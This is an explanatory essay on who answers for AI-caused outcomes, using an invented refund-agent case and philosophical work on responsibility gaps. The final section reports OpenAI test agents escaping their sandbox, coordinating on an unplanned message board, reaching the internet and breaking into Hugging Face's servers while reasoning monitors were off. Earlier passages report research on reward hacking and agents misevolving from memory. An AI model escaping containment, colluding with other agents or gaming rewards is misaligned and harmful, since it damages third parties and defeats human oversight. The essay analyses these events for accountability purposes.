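# Who answers for an outcome shaped by human instructions, built-in objectives and AI updates

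## What accountability requires, and three sources of an AI system's behaviour

Accountability for artificial intelligence is the question of who must answer, and to whom, when an AI system does something that matters, such as paying out money, deleting records or giving harmful advice. People have long asked the same question about other machines, but it is harder to answer for systems that take loosely worded tasks, work towards a score and change while people are using them. The behaviour of such a system has several sources, controlled by different people, often in different organisations. Philosophers, lawyers and management scholars all write about the problem, but they use "responsibility" to mean rather different things, so some of the work is sorting out vocabulary.

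An invented example illustrates most of these terms. The support team of an online furniture shop uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to answer customers and pay refunds. The team lead has told it to "be generous with customers who have had a bad time", but has not mentioned the shop's rule that refunds stop thirty days after delivery. The operations manager has configured the agent to close tickets as fast as it can, and paying a refund closes a ticket faster than arguing with the customer. For two months this goes well, because the agent checks with the team lead whenever a late request comes in. Then the company that makes the underlying model replaces it overnight with a newer version that asks fewer questions. By Friday the agent has paid sixty refunds to people whose thirty days ran out long ago.

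The team lead's instruction is a *directive*, which is anything a person tells the system to do or not do. Directives include prompts, the standing "system prompt" that configures the system, the permissions it holds and the choice to give it this task at all. The speed target is an *optimisation criterion*, a measure that somebody has trained or configured the system to raise. Other examples are rewards in training, test scores and user approval. The overnight swap is an *adaptive update*, which is any change in the system's behaviour over time, through further training, a new model version, a changed system prompt, new tools or stored memory. These categories overlap, since a changed system prompt is both a directive and an update. The model company is the *developer*, which builds the model. The shop is the *deployer*, which puts the model to work in a product or organisation. The team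 lead is the *user*, who gives the system tasks.

### How the three sources mix

The three-way split comes from *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which holds that outcomes reflect the interaction of human directives, embedded optimisation criteria and adaptive updates, and that this interaction blurs the boundaries of responsibility. A bad result then has competing explanations. People may have failed to oversee the system, the system may have adapted, or misaligned incentives may have distorted the work. At the furniture shop, the finance director can say that the team lead should have watched the refunds, the team lead can reply that the model changed under her, and both can point to the speed target. All of these explanations are true, but they don't settle who should answer for the result.

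Part of the difficulty, according to Lou and colleagues, is that trade-offs between goals move inside the agent's changing decision policy, so no one can identify when somebody made the choice. Nobody at the shop decided to give up the thirty-day rule for speed. Lou and colleagues also warn that the measures an organisation uses to judge its people may clash with the one its AI is optimising. If the shop judges the team lead on monthly refund costs but runs the agent on closing speed, the two measures will conflict without anyone intending it.

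The paper is a conceptual commentary that sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment. It leaves open how mismatched incentives distort accountability. Its three readings also don't correspond neatly to the three sources, since someone can write careful instructions and then oversee the system lazily, or do the reverse. The scheme's value depends on whether the sources interact or can be investigated one at a time, and other researchers have evidence on this.

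An update can change how well a model handles a vague instruction. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected sixty plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and measured how often models met the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so a shop could run on a vague instruction for two months without noticing a problem. When the model version changed, 5.9% of the unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, nearly double the rate for stated ones. One minor revision of OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support information. Model companies sometimes make such changes without announcing them. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025,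 so the exact figures will have aged, but a new version can still change the defaults that a vague instruction relies on. Writing every requirement down doesn't fully solve the problem, since accuracy fell by as much as 19% when Yang and colleagues added more requirements to the prompt.

Criteria and updates can be tangled more tightly still. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past cases and their ratings. Refunds go with good ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. No company has shipped a new model in this story. Shao and colleagues treat an agent as having four changeable parts, θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), and write each step of its development as

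θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent did on its last task, r is the feedback it received, and f is the rule that turns these into the next version of the agent. The optimisation criterion enters through r. In such a system the criterion helps to write the update, and after a few hundred tasks there is no clean way to say which of the two produced a given refund.

The researchers tested the effect with forty cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each giving the agent a memory of earlier actions and their ratings, followed by a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the action with the best record of past success at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. This is *reward hacking*,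 scoring well on the measure without doing the task as intended. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the 60% figure is much better evidence of how heavily agents rely on misleading memories than of how often real businesses would end up with them. In another test, a coding agent built its memory from its own work, distilling strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%. A deployer who lets an agent learn from routine work would have had little reason to expect that.

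In an earlier review, *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) discussed both assigning well-defined roles and *role fluidity*, the shifting of tasks such as planning, deciding, doing and checking between people and AI during joint work. They counted role fluidity as a strength, since flexible teams cope better with surprises. The 2026 paper adds that it also blurs credit and blame further. In the shop's first week, the agent proposed each refund and the team lead approved it. By the fourth week, she was approving them in batches. Then the agent suggested that it pay anything under £200 itself, checking with her only on late requests, and she typed "fine". It is hard to say which of them set the £200 limit. If the customer ratings had gone up instead, she would have had the same trouble claiming credit for the improvement at her annual review.

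Lou and colleagues call her current situation "oversight decoupling". She can tell from the closing tickets and well-written replies how the work is going, but she can no longer see how the policy behind them is changing.

### Causal, role, legal and moral responsibility

Someone who says "The agent was responsible for the refunds" may be describing what caused them or trying to dodge blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish the senses of "responsible" by adapting a classification from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

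*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Their test is whether the contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. At the shop, the vague instruction, the speed target, the new model version and the absence of any cap on the agent's total payments all pass. The test is easy to pass, and it doesn't measure the size of a contribution, which requires separate methods.

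*Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues think it fair to impose such a duty only if it is clear, suits the context, is feasible in practice and does not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an infeasible duty is having to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. The team lead faces a milder version of the same problem if she must both check every refund and keep the queue moving at the agent's pace, because she will fail at one of them.

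*Legal responsibility* is liability to punishment or to paying compensation. The conditions vary by area of law. For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. *Moral responsibility* has two grades. In the first, an outcome is attributable to someone, so others can properly ask for their reasons, but the person may have good reasons and deserve no blame. In the second, the person also deserves blame because they fell short of something others could reasonably expect of them.

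An AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be legally or morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and, on the standard philosophical view, not a moral agent. A few philosophers reject that view of moral agency.

Most of the practical damage comes from confusing the senses, usually by treating the nearest cause as the person at fault. Porter and colleagues call a human operator who absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure a "moral crumple zone", and one who absorbs the legal liability a "liability sink". Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent. Weak safety culture and missing safeguards upstream also contributed to the death, but she alone carried liability, because Uber settled the family's civil case out of court and prosecutors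 found the company not criminally liable.

### Accountability as a relation

Moral responsibility already makes it proper to ask for someone's reasons, but Porter and colleagues leave out the question of whom an actor is responsible to, partly to keep their scheme simple. That question is central to the standard definition of *accountability*, which Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public administration. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose any, but without that possibility the actor is only providing information.

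This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which "accountable" is often a compliment. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, later distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and only the mechanism lets an outsider check whether anybody had to answer for anything. The narrower sense also separates accountability from transparency. The shop might keep a *provenance record*, a log that ties each refund to the instruction, model version, permissions and approvals behind it. Such a log would help a great deal, but nobody is accountable in Bovens's sense until a particular person can use it to question another particular person, who may face consequences.

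In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply the definition to AI. They argue that any accountability relation must specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence, along with its setting and procedure. In their example, a bank that uses AI to grant loans answers to a customer for its credit-scoring algorithm. The customer complains that the data are discriminatory, asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised.

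Asking the same questions about the refunds reveals several accountability relations, some of which work better than others. The operations manager answers to the finance director for choosing the speed target, is judged by the shop's refund policy, and could lose a bonus, so that relation works. The shop answers under consumer law to any customer from whom it now tries to reclaim money. The developer ought to answer to the shop for the overnight change, but if the contract lets it alter the model whenever it likes, the shop can ask why and has no standard for judging the reply. Novelli and colleagues treat recognition of authority and of standards as a precondition of accountability, so without it any explanation the developer gives is voluntary.

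The agent itself does not seem able to answer for the outcome on Bovens's definition, which requires an actor who feels obliged to come forward and to whom the consequences matter. The agent can produce an explanation on request, and the shop can retrain it or switch it off. Porter and colleagues note that some scholars count these measures as a weak sanction, but on Bovens's definition they look more like repair.

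Novelli and colleagues also point out that accountability and moral responsibility can exist without each other. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it did nothing wrong. A person may also feel responsible for a mistake without having to answer to anyone for it.

### Control and knowledge

Blame has stricter conditions than an obligation to explain. Philosophers usually hold that a person must have caused the outcome and met two further conditions, which Porter and colleagues state in the usual form. The *control condition* is that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure. The *knowledge condition* is that the person did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If either condition is not met, the person has an excuse. The refund case is awkward because each source of the agent's behaviour gives a different person an excuse.

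The team lead chose her words freely, but she did not know what effect they would have. She had two months of evidence about how the agent acted on them, and nobody told her when the same words began to produce different behaviour. Telling an agent with access to the company's money to "be generous" was arguably careless, but her experience gave her reason to rule out this particular failure, late refunds without a check.

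The operations manager's position is mostly the reverse. Anyone who has run a call centre has seen how speed targets affect human staff, so he could have foreseen the problem in general terms. He had complete control over the policy, since he picked the target, but almost none over any single refund, because the agent applied the target ticket by ticket and no refund came to him for approval. He still seems the best candidate for blame at the shop.

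The developer's engineers controlled the model and chose to release the new version, but they had no view of this shop and had seen neither the instruction nor the target. For most customers, a model that asks fewer questions may have been an improvement. Whether the engineers could have foreseen the outcome depends a good deal on how it is described. They could not have foreseen sixty late refunds at a furniture retailer, but they could surely have foreseen that some deployers would have come to rely on the old version's habit of asking. Porter and colleagues make the general point that how an event is described often influences where people place responsibility for it, and disputes about foreseeability are often disputes about which description to use.

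Knowledge is divided in the same way in medicine, where more is at stake. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes a developer that built the model without seeing the patient, a clinician who saw the patient but may not understand how the model reached its output, and a hospital that bought the system but may lack the expertise to evaluate it. The paper proposes naming an owner in advance for each of six functions, including validating the model, checking its outputs and detecting harm.

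If every excuse holds, the result is a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which it seems that someone should be responsible for an outcome but no one meets the conditions. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) traces such gaps to the way people structure delegation and to goals they leave under-specified or in conflict, rather than to the complexity of the system. Its historical cases, which include the bronze giant Talos, the Golem and early automata, offer little evidence about software that changes overnight, but its explanation fits the shop rather well. Whoever gave the agent power to pay refunds without a weekly cap could have seen the financial risk without understanding language models.

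### Many hands

Long before AI, students of government called part of this the *problem of many hands*, meaning the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. Bovens describes policies that pass through successive desks and committees, with members who leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. An organisation's conduct then comes out of "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The operations manager's speed target will become one of these orphaned decisions as soon as he changes jobs.

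Bovens lists four ways a forum can get round the problem, all open to the shop's finance director. She can treat the organisation as the actor and attribute the loss to the shop, which is quick but teaches nobody anything specific. She can take a hierarchical approach and have the head of support explain, regardless of what that person did. Under collective accountability, she could pick any member of the team to answer for the whole, though Bovens thinks this suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. He considers the fourth option, holding each person to account in proportion to their actual contribution, morally far more adequate, but it is also the only one that requires her to know what each person contributed.

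Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI reduces to the problem of many hands and the question of whether groups can be responsible. Much of the refund story supports this. If the agent were replaced by a confused temp with a speed target, most of the same people would have most of the same excuses. The comparison is weaker in two respects. A forum can ask the temp what they were thinking, and the temp has something to lose. A decision at another company also would not change how the temp behaves on Wednesday night, as it did with the agent.

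The involvement of another company also matters for the strategies, because Bovens was writing about people inside one public organisation, under one chain of command. The developer, deployer and user of an AI system are usually spread across more than one organisation. The finance director can summon the team lead and the operations manager, but not the other company's engineers who released the new version. Unless the contract requires the company to tell her, she may not even learn of the release.

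## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

In the refund case, each person had an excuse, but some of the excuses were better than others. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn on the job, everyone's excuse can be good at once. Matthias was writing about lifts, planetary rovers and toy robots, long before language models, but much of the later debate starts from this paper. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

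1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a machine that learns while it operates can neither control nor foresee what it will do.
3. The machine's operator cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So, for some of what such machines do, no one is responsible.

Premise 1 combines the familiar control and knowledge conditions. Matthias adds that control normally passes from maker to operator through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the device does in normal use, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A manual for a learning machine, however, cannot list what the machine will do once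 it has learned.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, and the rover's decision was based on data it collected after landing. Operators also can't always supervise a machine. A machine for diagnosing lung cancer may be used in a rural area because there is no pathologist there, and a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower is too fast for anyone to supervise.

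Matthias largely takes premise 4 for granted, as most philosophers do. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises the view of one exception, List, who thinks AI systems might bear responsibility in the way organisations do.

Even if all four premises are true, step 5 does not yet amount to a gap. Matthias also describes an ordinary rover, steered from Earth, that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. No one is responsible for that loss either. Society calls it an accident and absorbs the loss, and Matthias sees nothing wrong with this. To treat the learning rover differently, the argument needs the further premise that somebody *ought* to be responsible. Matthias says little to defend it. The worry seems to be mainly about scale. A society that can absorb an occasional lost rover may cope less well once learning machines do much of its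 work.

### Where directives, criteria and updates enter

The argument depends mostly on adaptive updates. Matthias notes that a system learning by trial and error has to make errors, so its creator must permit them instead of eliminating them. This supports both premise 2, about makers, and premise 3, about operators, but only if the machine learns in use. The furniture shop's model did not learn in use; another company deliberately replaced it, which leaves the shop with less control and the maker with as much as before. The agent that Shao and colleagues described, which built up a memory of customer ratings and began handing out refunds, is much closer to what Matthias had in mind.

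The optimisation criterion is a problem for premise 2, because people choose it and can often roughly foresee its effects. Matthias's learning lift minimises overall waiting time, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular wait. But minimising the total will sometimes make one passenger wait a very long time, and an engineer could have foreseen this and capped the longest wait. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then injures a child. Somebody decided what would count as good performance for that dog. The designers of the cancer machine chose to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers.

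Directives matter mostly to premise 3. The operators in Matthias's examples give very few, whereas someone who tells a language-model agent what to achieve and which accounts it may use has a good deal of influence over what happens next. But Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can depart from its user's prompt through misalignment, through error, or because a third party has slipped instructions into the material it reads.

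### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias found only one of at least four responsibility gaps, the *culpability gap*, in which no one deserves blame for a wrong. Their example is an avoidable crash involving a partly automated car. One company built the car, others supplied its software, the data came from thousands of other drivers, and public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. Perhaps none of them could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.

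A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own reasons to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient. A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot explain their decisions to a public forum. Welfare claimants once dealt with case workers who had some discretion, but much of that discretion has moved to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors. In the United States, some contractors could not or would not explain why their benefit systems had failed.

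The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties people have before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that its effects on privacy are not her job. Other people know their duty but can't carry it out, such as soldiers who have too little training with a new weapon and whose superiors press them to use it in a certain way.

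One of these gaps can close while another stays open. Suppose the hospital buys a diagnostic system that shows its reasoning. The doctor can now explain her decision to the patient, but if the system makes a rare error that nobody could have foreseen, there is still no one to blame. Conversely, a court could find a contractor's engineer negligent while the claimants never learn why their payments stopped.

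The gaps also affect each other, since people who can expect a good excuse have less reason to take care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and companies were producing the culpability gap long before learning machines. In their view, AI adds opacity and unpredictability to an old problem, a more modest claim than Matthias's.

### Releasing the machine was a choice

Companies can choose not to sell a lift that learns. A company that releases a machine it can't predict knows that it can't predict it, so we can blame the company for releasing it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, develop this into an account of indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we can blame the driver for not keeping away from it while still sober. We can also blame someone else, such as a person who sabotaged the car.

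Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what an organisation or machine does, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators, who make its actions possible. In their example, a factory machine injures a worker. The people running the plant that day have an excuse because the safety officers and managers had failed to put crucial protections in place, so the blame moves to those officers and managers. Even a fully self-driving car, which has no operator, has enablers.

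Matthias partly anticipated this. He concedes in one footnote that a manufacturer might answer for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In another, he argues that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. This second reply looks weak, because a drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian will be in the road either, and no one accepts that as an excuse. The lack of a safer alternative is a better defence. A clinic with no pathologist may be right to use an imperfect cancer test that its makers have tested and labelled honestly, and in that case the decision to use it deserves no blame. So the objection defeats Matthias only where the release was careless.

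*Mele's Digital Zygote* argues that, given how neural networks work, their developers are responsible either for all of a network's actions or for none. Full responsibility would discourage people from developing networks, and no responsibility would discourage people from using them. The paper denies that this creates a special responsibility gap, on the grounds that human beings are in exactly the same position, and suggests treating the matter as one of managing risk. The dilemma is less troubling if developers are blamed for the decision to release a network, since only some releases are careless.

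### When several teams made the choice

Tracing is easy in the drunk driver's case because the same person drank and drove. Suppose instead that the model company in the refund case had split its release among four teams. One trained the model to ask fewer questions, because customers had complained about them. Another checked that the model still completed its tasks. A product team made automatic upgrades the default, and the lawyers wrote a contract that allowed changes without notice. Each decision is defensible, and no team knew everything the other three knew. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves mention that a corporate wrong can build up from failings that are each too slight to blame anyone for.

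It may still be possible to blame whoever had the job of combining the separate pieces of work. Somebody divided up the work, and somebody usually approves a release. If that person never asked what would happen to customers who relied on the old model's questions, this is an ordinary failure of management. If nobody had the job, the fault lies with whoever designed the process. *Governing AI through character*, a study of public texts from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that the writers of the model's guiding principles, prompt designers, judges, users and the people who decide on deployment all influence its conduct. But the company controlled how the work passed between them. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes a similar point about deployers, who typically control an enterprise system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, however fragmented the firm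 is.

The other possibility is to blame the company itself. The philosopher David Copp considers a case where every member of an organisation has an excuse, yet it seems implausible that nobody is to blame. He concludes that the organisation must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a strong wish to blame someone cannot turn a company into a moral agent if it responds only to its own interests.

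This route is even harder when AI does part of the company's work. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in producing it. If AI agents ran the checks in the example, and the new version went out automatically once it passed them, the company might not meet that condition.

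The objection therefore holds reasonably well when the work is split among teams within one company, but it is much weaker when the work is split across several companies. Nobody divided the work between the furniture shop and the model company, so no manager was responsible for reviewing the whole.

*Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* by Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) analyses this setting, organisations that use large language models, in terms of many agents, many levels and many interactions. In the refund case, the agents include the team lead, the operations manager, the engineers and, in a weaker sense, the AI. The levels are the individual, the shop and the model company, each of which made decisions, and an excuse that works at one level may not work at another. An engineer who had never heard of the shop can plead ignorance, but the engineer's employer can hardly claim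 not to know about its own contract.

The interactions are easiest to overlook. "Be generous" was fairly harmless with the old model and expensive with the new one, and the team lead had stopped checking closely because the agent had done well so far. A complete list of contributors, with an organisation chart for each company, would show neither interaction. Krook, who cites Constantinescu and Kaptein on many hands, adds that even a single request involves several sets of instructions, including the system prompt, the user's prompt, text the model has generated for itself, and the output of tools and other agents. A many-hands problem may therefore arise even when only one person is using the system.

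### Answering without being at fault

People often answer for harm that was not their fault. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) takes examples from Helen Nissenbaum, such as harm caused by a person's subordinate, pet or technology. A company could likewise promise, before release, to answer for whatever its system does. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes a similar practical step, naming an owner for each safety function in advance, and strict liability is a similar idea in law.

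A promise to answer for harm settles who will explain and who will pay, but it can't make anyone blameworthy. If people treat the volunteer as a culprit, they commit the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules will be enough without any change in moral and social practice. The promise also has to come before the harm, and it covers only what the promiser had in mind. The model company might agree to answer for its model's false statements and never think of a shop's refund policy.

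### Whether ordinary practice already copes

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises Tigard (2021) as holding that the supposed responsibility gap disappears once we are clear about our concepts. Everyday life offers some support for this view, because people have always lived among agents they cannot fully predict. When a toddler breaks a neighbour's window with a ball, nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap, because the parents apologise, pay for the glass and watch the child more closely.

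*Find the Gap* suggests why this may not carry over to AI. Blame and apology work on people who are vulnerable to them. Software lacks the experiences that would make it vulnerable, and modern organisations often put their staff out of reach of the people they harm. The toddler's parents live next door to the broken window, but the engineers who released the new model have probably never heard of the furniture shop. This is a good reply to Tigard on accountability but a weaker one on culpability, since a person can deserve blame that never reaches them.

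Königs (2022) finds it unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci examine, had already argued in detail that some gaps are harmless. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller hold that society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person involved, with a failure rate as low as is technically feasible. Once society has done both, they see no moral problem in an accident for which no one is culpable.

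Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but find the argument close to circular. It relies on a standard of reasonable care, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They are right that several companies can influence one system without any of them controlling it. But setting a standard is much harder in some cases than in others. The shop, for example, had no weekly cap on refunds, which reasonable care would require by any standard.

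### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further than the other sceptics and argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed for it. But if blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to attribute it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. It must therefore be possible to attribute the blame, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

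Some critics of this argument think people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook excuses or those who enabled the harm, or because they compare the machine with an adult. These critics say a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child causes harm.

The proof depends heavily on the word "fitting". Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could say instead that victims reasonably expect somebody to be at fault and nobody is, which may be sad but is not contradictory. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that there are other useful conceptions of a responsibility gap, but set them aside. Their replacement, the *control gap*, is useful even to people who reject the proof. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral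 reasons and act on them. In practice, the measure is risk. A drunk driver poses an unacceptable risk to others, whereas a careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if both hit someone.

Enablers then have a duty to close control gaps, through human control, safety engineering or social control, or conceivably by building machines that are moral agents. Looking for control gaps has an advantage over assigning blame, because an inspector can find a gap before anyone gets hurt. The shop's agent plausibly had one from its first day, when it could pay refunds without limit. But the duty falls on enablers in general, so when there are many, somebody still has to work out which of them should have acted.

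### What a real gap would have to look like

In the following cases, a harm leaves a real responsibility gap only if it meets two conditions. First, somebody ought to answer for it, unlike the accidents people accept from bridges. A good sign is that the system posed more risk than it should have. Second, everyone who contributed has a good excuse, including those who chose the criterion, released the update, divided up the work or decided that no one needed to check. If companies can deserve blame at all, they must have excuses too.

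Only a case with no one to blame would be a gap in Matthias's sense. If investigators can't discover who was at fault, there is still someone to blame. The same is true when the blame falls on the wrong person or when several people share it, though *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts both of these situations as kinds of liability gap, along with cases in which no actor is liable.

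The refund case fails the test because the operations manager could have foreseen the effect of a speed target and the shop could have capped the payments. Few cases are likely to pass, since an unacceptable risk usually means that somebody neglected a duty. A case would be most likely to pass if someone had to see the directive, the criterion and the update together to notice the danger, but no one could see all three and no one had a duty to make that possible.

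Accountability must be checked separately, because it can fail even when it is obvious who is to blame. Lechterman requires agreed terms, which the shop and the model company lacked, and also requires that those who owe an account be able to give it.

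## The OpenAI test models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI controlled the agents' instructions, objectives and model updates, whereas in the refund case these came from different people at two companies. OpenAI also kept detailed logs, so it was unusually well placed to explain what had happened.

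Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation. The company published it on 26 August as a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret these events, though several of its published findings are unflattering to it.

### The tests and the early warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software, then prove it by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable scale, which OpenAI never meant to release and which did most of the damage.

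OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. This began to fail in training, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible, and the agent kept trying. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

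On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it fail completely. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point and did not see the significance of agents communicating with each other.

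### The break-in and the search for its source

On 8 July the agents got out of the test environment and onto the public internet. They also built a new message board. They were looking for ExploitGym answers, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites the state's lawsuit for a count of about 700 attacking agents and reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. A larger group of about 1,200 agents used the message board that week, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of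 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 19 July, when the agents were already attacking OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

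California disputes part of this sequence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. That would mean OpenAI's monitoring missed the problem entirely, rather than catching it late as in OpenAI's version. Even in OpenAI's version, nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and the discovery of its source.

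As far as the published record shows, no human knew during those nine days who had hacked Hugging Face. This is unusual because ordinary hackers know what they did, even though their victims often can't identify them. Hugging Face could study what the intruder had done on its servers, but the agents had used other people's accounts, so tracing the logins would have led first to the account owners. Only OpenAI had the records that tied the actions to a particular test.

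A victim can't demand an explanation from an operator it can't identify. In this case, OpenAI searched its own records, recognised its agents and came forward. A company with poorer logs might never have found out that its agents were responsible, and a less honest one could have kept quiet. In either case, a provenance record kept by the operator wouldn't help the victim.

### What OpenAI had told the agents, and what it had switched off

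The directives in this case include the choice of task, the system prompt and the safeguards OpenAI left out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, to measure its models' full ability, it had run the test without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous cyber activity.

After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall more than 100-fold, though this is a favourable result rather than an average. Because OpenAI compared the setups directly, this is the best evidence from the incident that directives influence a model's behaviour. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell from this result how much the wording of the instructions contributed.

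A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, either. Suppose one agent in ten would attack infrastructure under the bare test setup. The production setup would cut that to one in a thousand, which still leaves about one agent among the 1,200 that used the message board. That agent could have posted its discoveries for the rest.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure. It had a less obvious reason to leave out the monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, since reading an agent's reasoning need not change what the agent can do. OpenAI already ran these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached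 Hugging Face, though that system may be better than the one available in July.

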